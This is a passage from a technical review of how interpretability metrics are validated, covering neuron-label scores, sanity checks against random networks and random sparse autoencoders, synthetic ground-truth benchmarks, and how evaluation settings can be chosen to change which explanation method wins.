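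The group's own method, Linear Explanations, performed best in the new study. It describes a unit by a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The result may well be right, since crowd workers judged the images and one of the methods it beat also came from the group. But the 2024 paper that introduced Linear Explanations had already evaluated it by correlation, and one version of it learns from the same image-and-text model that the new study used to select images. The group has shown that researchers can find and publish faults in their own metrics, but this took about two years, and by then researchers had used the faulty metrics to support several published methods. The corrected ranking would be more convincing if it came from people with no method in the comparison.

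A later paper from the group is a reminder that a precise score can still be the wrong one. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how far a score measured on a sample of inputs can be from its true value over all inputs. For accuracy, with $n$ random inputs and a list of $|C|$ candidate labels, the error for every label is at most

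$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 photographs, 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 2.3 percentage points. In their simulations, accuracy needed the fewest inputs of five metrics to reach a given precision.

But accuracy failed both of the group's earlier tests, and the guarantee doesn't fix this. If a unit is active on 0.1% of photographs, a completely wrong label that fits a different 0.1% still has an accuracy of 99.8%, only 0.2 points below a perfect score. The bound of 2.3 points is more than ten times that gap, so it is too loose to separate the wrong label from the right one. Yan and colleagues also resample the photographs to check whether a unit keeps its label, and they prove a guarantee for this procedure too, assuming that the right label is on the list and that the metric scores it above all the others by some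 margin. The first paper's tests show how often the second assumption would be unsafe.

### Mild and disruptive changes

Two years before these tests, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) proposed MetaQuantus, a more general scheme for evaluating metrics of heat maps, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They reason that a score computed from an unverifiable explanation is unverifiable too. Researchers can still check whether the score behaves consistently.

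The scheme makes two kinds of change to the input or the network's weights. A mild change adds so little noise that the network predicts the same class. The metric should then give similar scores and rank explanation methods in the same order. A disruptive change adds enough noise to alter the prediction, and the scores should then fall. Hedström and colleagues measure how well a metric meets these expectations in four ways and average the results into a mark between 0 and 1.

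Researchers tested ten metrics on networks that classify everyday photographs. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the lowest- and highest-scoring metrics were both intended to measure faithfulness. Faithfulness Correlation, which checks whether altering the parts that a heat map marks as important changes the output accordingly, scored lowest. After mild noise, an explanation method kept its rank only about a third of the time, as would be expected if the three methods compared were ranked at random.

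Metrics based on human annotations had the opposite problem, often failing to react to disruption. The Pointing Game checks whether the brightest point of a heat map lies inside the region people marked as the object. Its score fell in fewer than 20% of cases after a disruptive change. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the marked regions are so large that the brightest point of almost any heat map falls inside them. Another reason may be that the Pointing Game gives only a yes or a no, and an unchanged answer counts as a failure to react.

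Most good metrics could not reach a mark of 1, because one of the mark's four parts is an average p-value from a statistical test, which would be only about 0.5 for a metric on which mild noise has no systematic effect. The expectation about disruptive changes is also questionable, because MetaQuantus disrupts the network and then generates a new heat map from it. If the explanation method is good, the new map may describe the disrupted network accurately, and in that case a valid measure of faithfulness should not fall. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this problem by damaging only the label and leaving the unit unchanged, so the explanation has almost certainly become worse. Hedström and colleagues themselves stress that a reliable metric need not be valid.

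*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes another way to be sure which explanation is wrong when a language model explains its own answers. Experimenters make two versions of the model by editing what it has learned. Both should answer "no" to the same question, one because it treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other because it treats London as the capital. Each version's reason is the wrong explanation for the other version's answer, and a good metric should tell the right reason from the wrong one. Both reasons read equally well, so a metric that rewards only fluent writing would fail. The method depends on the edits having worked as intended.

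### Cases with a known answer

In the 2024 paper *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues used last-layer units to check a metric for written descriptions of units. CoSy uses an image generator to produce 50 images from a description, then compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary control photographs. One score, the AUC, is the share of pairs of generated and control images in which the generated image activates the unit more. The other is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, in standard deviations of the control activations.

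For 50 last-layer units in each of four networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. Random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, about the same as guessing. AUC clearly separated the two, but a random name is an easy mistake to detect. For example, we would not expect pictures of submarines to activate a "coffee mug" unit.

Slightly wrong descriptions are harder to detect. CoSy had passed its developers' check, but in later tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, both of its measures failed when labels were missing, as scores dropped for only 53% and 60% of real units. The "pets" unit shows why. Every generated picture of a dog would activate it, so "dog" could score as well as "pet". Some control photographs may contain the concept without being labelled, and Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reason to choose measures that tolerate missing labels.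 They suggest combining a test of precision on generated images with a test of recall on real ones.

Kopf and colleagues then used CoSy on hidden units, whose correct descriptions nobody knows. Descriptions from a method called MILAN, such as "white areas", scored little better than guesses. But image generators have trouble drawing "white areas", so the low score may be partly due to the generator.

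### Truth about the data and truth about the model

For heat maps and other measures of how much each part of an input matters, researchers can go further and build the whole dataset. Suppose they invent data with four features, A, B, C and D, in which the correct answer depends only on A and B. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, points out that a model trained on this data may have learned to rely on C and D instead. If researchers treat "A and B" as the correct explanation of any such model, they will count an accurate explanation of this one as wrong. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a trained network whose behaviour does not match the supposed ground truth of its data.

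One solution is to build the model by hand as well, as *XAI-Units* (2025) does. Researchers can then be sure of the correct explanation, but the model hasn't been trained, and training is what makes real models hard to explain.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep a trained model and measure what matters to it. Their framework builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The true importance of a part $S_j$ in a picture $x$ is the change in the model's output when they erase the part:

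$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Erasing part of a photograph usually produces an image unlike those the model was trained on. FunnyBirds avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. Its importance values come from the model's behaviour, so they remain usable even when the model makes many mistakes.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, to time series made by tracing a bird's outline, and to tables with three numerical features. They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. Gradient and Integrated Gradients use the slope of the model's output, while LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE change parts of the input and record what happens to the output. "Overlap" in this table compares how an explanation and the truth distribute importance (1 is perfect), and AUC measures how well the explanation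 separates important places from random ones (0.5 is guessing):

| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, overlap | Tables, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |

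No method's explanations came close to the true ones on every kind of data it was tested on. On silhouettes, the same LIME explanations ranked last when scored by overlap and first when scored by AUC. LIME separated the bird from the background well but divided the importance badly among the bird's parts. So even when the true explanation is known, somebody still has to choose how to measure the distance from it.

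Which explanation method scores best also depends on how true importance is defined. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature decreases by one of 100 small steps. This is nearly the slope, which Gradient computes, so Gradient's score of 0.98 follows almost directly from the definition. LIME and KernelSHAP set features to zero, so they measure something somewhat different. Erasing one part at a time also undervalues parts that carry the same information, such as a beak and a tail that would each identify the bird.

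Researchers can also use a known explanation to test other metrics. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) does this with transparent models, whose reasoning is fully known, by comparing each metric's result with how far the explanation actually is from the truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite this study and three other evaluations, and report that all four found many widely used metrics unreliable, with results that change with the experimental setting.

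### From built cases to real models

How well a result carries over to real models depends on what caused it. Recall fails the extra-labels test because its formula leaves out every input that doesn't activate the unit. Accuracy fails because those inputs outnumber the ones that do. Both failures follow from arithmetic, so they will recur in any model with rare concepts, whatever its size.

Good results on built cases are weaker evidence. Correlation did best on last-layer units, but training makes each of those units detect a single named concept. A hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things, or to a visual pattern that has no name, and then it may have no single correct label. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on their last-layer results. Similarly, a method that correctly divides importance among six parts of a cartoon bird may fail on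 a photograph whose relevant parts have no clear boundaries.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between realistic data and known answers, and recommends developing methods on synthetic data before testing them with people on real data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also see their framework as a complement to tests on real applications. It makes sense to use cases built with known answers to eliminate metrics and methods. If a metric or method cannot find the known answer in a simple case, there is little reason to trust it in a harder one, but one that succeeds still needs further testing.

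## Whether scores fall for random networks and random features

A network with random weights has learned nothing, whatever its size, so researchers can use it as a baseline without already having a correct explanation to compare against. If a trained network and a copy with random weights get about the same score, a high score is no evidence that the method found something the trained network learned. The label may still be accurate, because an untrained unit can respond reliably to a word or an edge.

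### Heat maps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this reasoning to heat maps. Their simplest case is a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The gradient, a common explanation, measures how much the output changes with each input. Here it is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights must change the explanation. With real image classifiers, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heat map with the original.

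Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can get more than 95% of its training images right by memorising them, but does no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Gradient maps and maps from another method, GradCAM, changed a great deal in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, which produces strikingly similar pictures by tracing outlines, without any trained model. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing and overlaps with the region people would mark as the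 bird, regardless of what the network has learned.

For some methods, the result depends on how one compares the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by magnitude of importance stayed similar. But the signs of the importance values, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, were scrambled almost at once.

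Later papers showed that the test itself can fail a useful method and pass a poor one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that randomising the top layers barely changes some statistics of the network's activations, so an accurate map may rightly stay similar. A noisy method can pass because its maps contain random variation. The finding about top layers is less help in defending Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even in fully random networks.

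### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three versions that have random weights and a control version whose input is noise.

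| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the vectors for tokens at the input and output |
| Noise control | The input: each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

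Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each version and layer, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature and then took the fuzzing test, in which it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results, and the random versions' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

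The control suggests that random models score so well because their SAE features can follow a string of letters regardless of its meaning, which makes it easy to predict when the features will be active. In a random network with fixed embeddings, the word "trainers" always enters as the same vector, so it produces similar activations each time, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another, from a re-randomised version, was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson".

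Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, across the passages that activate it most, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and $\log n$ for one that responds equally to $n$ tokens. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so entropy could distinguish trained models from random ones when the auto-interpretability score could not.

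High entropy doesn't guarantee quality, since the noise control had high entropy too. Entropy is more informative when combined with the auto-interpretability score. In random models, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and still had good descriptions, as one would expect of a feature for a meaning rather than a word. These features are hard to detect from the average auto-interpretability score because it also includes the many features that follow a single token.

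Heap and colleagues also trained some very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as the activations have dimensions and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones but had similar auto-interpretability scores.

### Structure that training did not create

One reply is that a random network is not an empty one. Text has a structure of its own, in which each passage uses only a few of the many possible words, and random layers may pass this on. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with an input $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly very small values, $D$ turns it into a shorter vector and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

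$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The result still combines the same few large values, but along different directions. In experiments with word vectors, a small random network even made the vectors easier to express with few features. On this account, an SAE trained on a random network correctly describes simple structure that is really there. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

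This is a good defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say their result does not rule out that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones. But if much of what the score picks up was already in the text, a high average is still poor evidence that the method has found what the model learned, which is how the score is usually read.

Another reply is that the scores do separate trained and random models in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which auto-interpretability scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In their own experiments, random models also scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. This weakens the reply, because the models people most want to understand are far larger than any they tested.

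A 2024 study found a clearer difference for board games such as chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If so, the scores may be worst at separating trained networks from random ones in language, where researchers use them most.

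### Metrics that do separate trained from random

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE metrics, compared SAEs from one layer of the trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model with SAEs from the same layer before training. The results depended on the metric:

| Metric | What it measures | Which SAEs scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few features predict a labelled concept, such as a person's profession | Trained model, clearly |
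| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender | Trained model, clearly |
| KL divergence score | How well the model's output survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations | Trained model, clearly |
| Auto-interpretability (detection) | How well a description predicts which passages activate a feature | Trained model, slightly |
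| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one category harms the recognition of that category alone | Random model |

The first two metrics use human labels, so agreement with human concepts can distinguish a trained model from a random one when the concept is something like a profession rather than a word. But part of the gap in scores comes from the models themselves. A classifier given all the activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so even an ideal SAE would score higher on the trained model. The 84% accuracy also means that the random model's activations retain a lot of information about human concepts.

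The KL divergence score has a similar problem, because a random model's predictions are essentially random, so even a good reconstruction has little to restore. Karvonen and colleagues also warn against reading much into the random model's better score on targeted probe perturbation. That metric measures changes in the accuracy of classifiers, which start from a much lower accuracy for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues designed the suite to compare different SAEs on one model, so comparing two models goes beyond its intended use.

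### Random features in a trained model

A comparison between trained and random models shows whether a score depends on what the model learned. It cannot show whether the score depends on what the SAE learned, since in both cases the SAE was free to learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

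- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that may move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The main experiments used one layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and SAEs with 73,728 features. In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the baselines scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test copies feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should then output Japan as the country for Paris but still give French as its language. The editing score averages how well the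 edit makes the intended change and how well it avoids unintended ones.

These figures do not come from a single baseline. For BatchTopK, one of the SAE designs they tested, the scores were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
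| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, with 1 as perfect. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing, and the 0.73 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does less well on probing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on rebuilding the activations, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

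The gaps are still much smaller than one would hope. Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing test, so a frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since the test uses the best one out of tens of thousands and some will match the concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a fair amount. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it was initially unrelated to. The closest of 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests.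 When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows much less movement, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance did not depend on the extra freedom.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for auto-interpretability, because the score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have an encoder that learned freely, and the soft-frozen version of BatchTopK averaged 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Auto-interpretability scores therefore fall when the activation patterns are random. But the other baselines scored high, so a high score is little evidence of whether a feature's direction is meaningful in the model.

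The editing results from the other two layers are hard to interpret. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at making the intended change with success at avoiding unintended ones. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in those layers, which means they could barely edit anything, so it is unsurprising that random SAEs did about as well. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B failed to train at all, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485.

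Results can also depend on what the experimenter randomises. In the SAEBench comparison, sparse probing clearly separated SAEs for trained models from SAEs for untrained ones, but here it only narrowly separated learned features from frozen ones. Network Dissection's rotation test randomised the axes of a layer, so it does not show how many concept detectors an untrained network would have.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

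Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and average number active at once, and compared each true feature with the nearest direction the SAE had learned.

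In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In that same case, BatchTopK, which limits the total across a batch of inputs and so can keep more features for some inputs than for others, recovered only 3, even though its explained variance was about 0.67.

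An SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong features. But the synthetic data contain no noise, so the right features in the right amounts would explain all of the variance, well above the 0.71 observed. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on middling reconstruction scores than on excellent ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK had both the best reconstruction and the best recovery, and with 20 active features the two measures ranked all four designs in the same order. Explained variance may therefore be a fair way to compare SAEs while showing little about whether any of them has learned the right features.

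TopK's advantage seemed to disappear on real activations, where its frozen versions also came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data. This does not quite follow, because if the standard metrics cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they also cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

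In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study AI models make similar mistakes, and should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate that has uncertainty and must outperform specific alternatives.

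The simplest alternative is random computation. A researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the real model and a score $T_b$ for each of $B$ random versions, then calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where the numerator counts the random versions that do at least as well. A small value means that random computation rarely explains the result. If none of 20 random versions reaches the real score, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Many such baselines need no new training, so the test is affordable for large models.

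*The Dead Salmons* applies this to probes, simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT, though later layers came closer. For parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the words themselves, so beating guessing doesn't show that the model learned it.

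A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through random layers they explained about 38%, and by the last layers the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, which had presumably learned some geography, so the experiment tests what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would have made the trained model's advantage look larger, so a report of such a test has to state exactly what was random.

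### When several explanations fit

Beating a random network does not make an explanation the only good one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. Statisticians call this property identifiability. *The Dead Salmons* defines it by treating an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that answers questions $q$ about the real one, such as what the output would be if a certain unit were switched off. Its error is

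$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

The paper gives an example with a tiny model. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit that contains only $A$, with $B$ fixed at 0, reproduces the output for every input, and so does one that contains only $B$. Interventions separate them:

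| Situation | Model | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A standard test of circuits uses only the first two rows, so all three circuits get a perfect score. Preferring small circuits rules out the only one that answers all four questions correctly, and it doesn't help choose between the other two, because they are mirror images. In a large network with many overlapping pathways, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the possible explanations. Until somebody finds them, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

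For methods that only predict or reconstruct activations, including SAEs, the ambiguity arises because too many explanations fit the data. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by requiring them to use familiar human concepts. That rule could leave only one explanation, but it would be unique only among those people can name. AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts suggest that the best account of the model may not be among them.

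Some researchers reply that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. *The Dead Salmons* answers that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, were statistical ones that researchers introduced case by case. Other researchers judge explanations by their usefulness, but the paper replies that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no baseline. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues avoided this problem by including a baseline in their prediction test.

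The framework's proponents say they do not intend it for exploratory research, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, or for studies of what people understand. They also acknowledge that developers can still choose questions and permitted explanations that favour their own method. The framework requires developers to state these choices so that readers can recognise assumptions they might otherwise mistake for findings.

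## How the choice of metric can decide which method wins

The developers of an explanation method usually choose the metric used to evaluate it, and sometimes they invent that metric themselves. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that researchers introduce many metrics as "by-products" of their own methods, to show the methods' advantages. They do not count such cases, but the well-known paper *RISE* (2018) fits their description. *RISE* introduced a heat-map method along with two metrics, deletion and insertion, which are now among the most popular tests of whether a heat map is faithful.

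Deletion removes an image's pixels, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the map is right, confidence should drop early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. RISE works by hiding random parts of an image, so the two metrics reward something close to what it measures. On the paper's example, a photograph of a goldfish, RISE had the best deletion score.

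Wang and Wang applied Pixel Flipping, an older metric similar to deletion, to an image classifier. At first, removing random pixels lowered the classifier's confidence faster than removing the pixels that GradCAM ranked highest, even though a random map is clearly not the better explanation. They argue that removing random pixels leaves scattered holes, which make the image unlike anything the classifier saw in training, whereas GradCAM's pixels form a solid patch. To check this, they removed random pixels from within GradCAM's patch, and confidence fell faster than with either map. The score therefore depends on how scattered the pixels are as well as how much they matter, which unfairly favors methods that produce speckled maps.

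### Changing one setting

A developer who dislikes one metric can usually find another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compared methods on 11 measures of faithfulness, and a method called occlusion came second on one measure and sixteenth on another. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that a developer can also change which method wins while keeping the same metric.

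They scored three methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits, from the MNIST dataset. The methods were Saliency (another name for the gradient), Kernel SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. The score is the area under a deletion curve, so lower is better. The only difference between the columns is what replaced the removed pixels:

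| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Saliency ranks first and LRP last when the replacement is noise, but LRP ranks first when the replacement is blurring. Both replacements are common, so a paper could report either column without anyone objecting.

The replacement is one of at least four settings that a researcher has to choose:

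- **Group size.** Removing one pixel at a time requires too many runs of the model and can trigger freak errors, but removing large groups makes the curve coarse.
- **Replacement.** Setting pixels to zero may suit photographs, but on a digit with a black background it often replaces black with black.
- **Normalisation.** Methods give importance values on different scales, and researchers may or may not rescale them first.
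- **Summary.** Some researchers compute the area under the curve, and others compute how well the importance of each group correlates with the model's outputs.

Wickstrøm and colleagues always used the area. They varied the other settings, using three group sizes, three replacements (blurring and two kinds of noise), and normalisation on or off, which gives 18 combinations. All these choices were common in earlier papers.

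They then treated the choice as an attack on the evaluation. In *intra-manipulation*, the attacker looks for the settings that give one method its best score. In *inter-manipulation*, the attacker wants that method to beat its rivals, and looks for the settings $a$ that maximise

$$F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a),$$

where $F$ is the score (defined so that higher is better), $e_m$ is the favoured method's explanation and the $e_{m'}$ are the rivals' explanations. Every method gets the same settings, so the comparison looks fair. On a set of small chest X-rays, this was enough to make any of the three methods win (lower is again better):

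| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the area appears to grow with the number of removal steps. For the same reason, the large gains from intra-manipulation, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on digits, are less impressive than they look. The order within each row is not affected.

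The attack could not make every method win. On digits, it could make LRP or Saliency win, but not Kernel SHAP. On pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency won every time.

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages a method's rank over all the settings:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}.$$

$A$ is the set of acceptable settings, $M$ is the number of methods, and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ under settings $a$, with 0 the best. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP means little.

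These averages also suggest that the attack could have been more effective. On ImageNet, LRP's average rank was better than Saliency's, so some settings must put LRP ahead, but the search for settings that favour LRP missed them.

Averaging across settings makes it harder to benefit from one lucky choice, but someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and the ranks depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Averaging also takes a lot of computation and treats all the settings as equally good. If only one replacement tests what the researcher wants to know, including the others makes the average a worse measure of it.

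Metrics that compare a heat map with a region people have marked are harder to manipulate in this way, because they usually have at most one setting. This is an advantage of human labels, but it does not make the scores valid. Wang and Wang built a simple digit classifier whose exact explanation always had its brightest point on the digit, so it scored 100% on the Pointing Game. They then changed the model so that the top left corner contributed most, and equally to every class. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and its explanation was still exact, but the score fell to 0%.

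### Why the replacement matters

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same instability on a larger scale. They ranked more than 15 methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. They also proved that the problem exists even for linear models.

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ from two pixels, and an image has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the second looks more important. If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by 1.5 on average for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, RISE, occlusion and Integrated Gradients get the best possible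 deletion score when deletion sets pixels to zero, and Saliency does when deletion adds noise. This may help explain why Saliency did best with noise on the digits, though that network was not linear.

Both answers are correct. One measures how much a pixel contributed to the output, and the other measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Wang and Wang use a similar example to argue that a metric is a fair test only of methods that share its goal. A ranking of methods with different goals partly reflects which goal the metric's designer had in mind.

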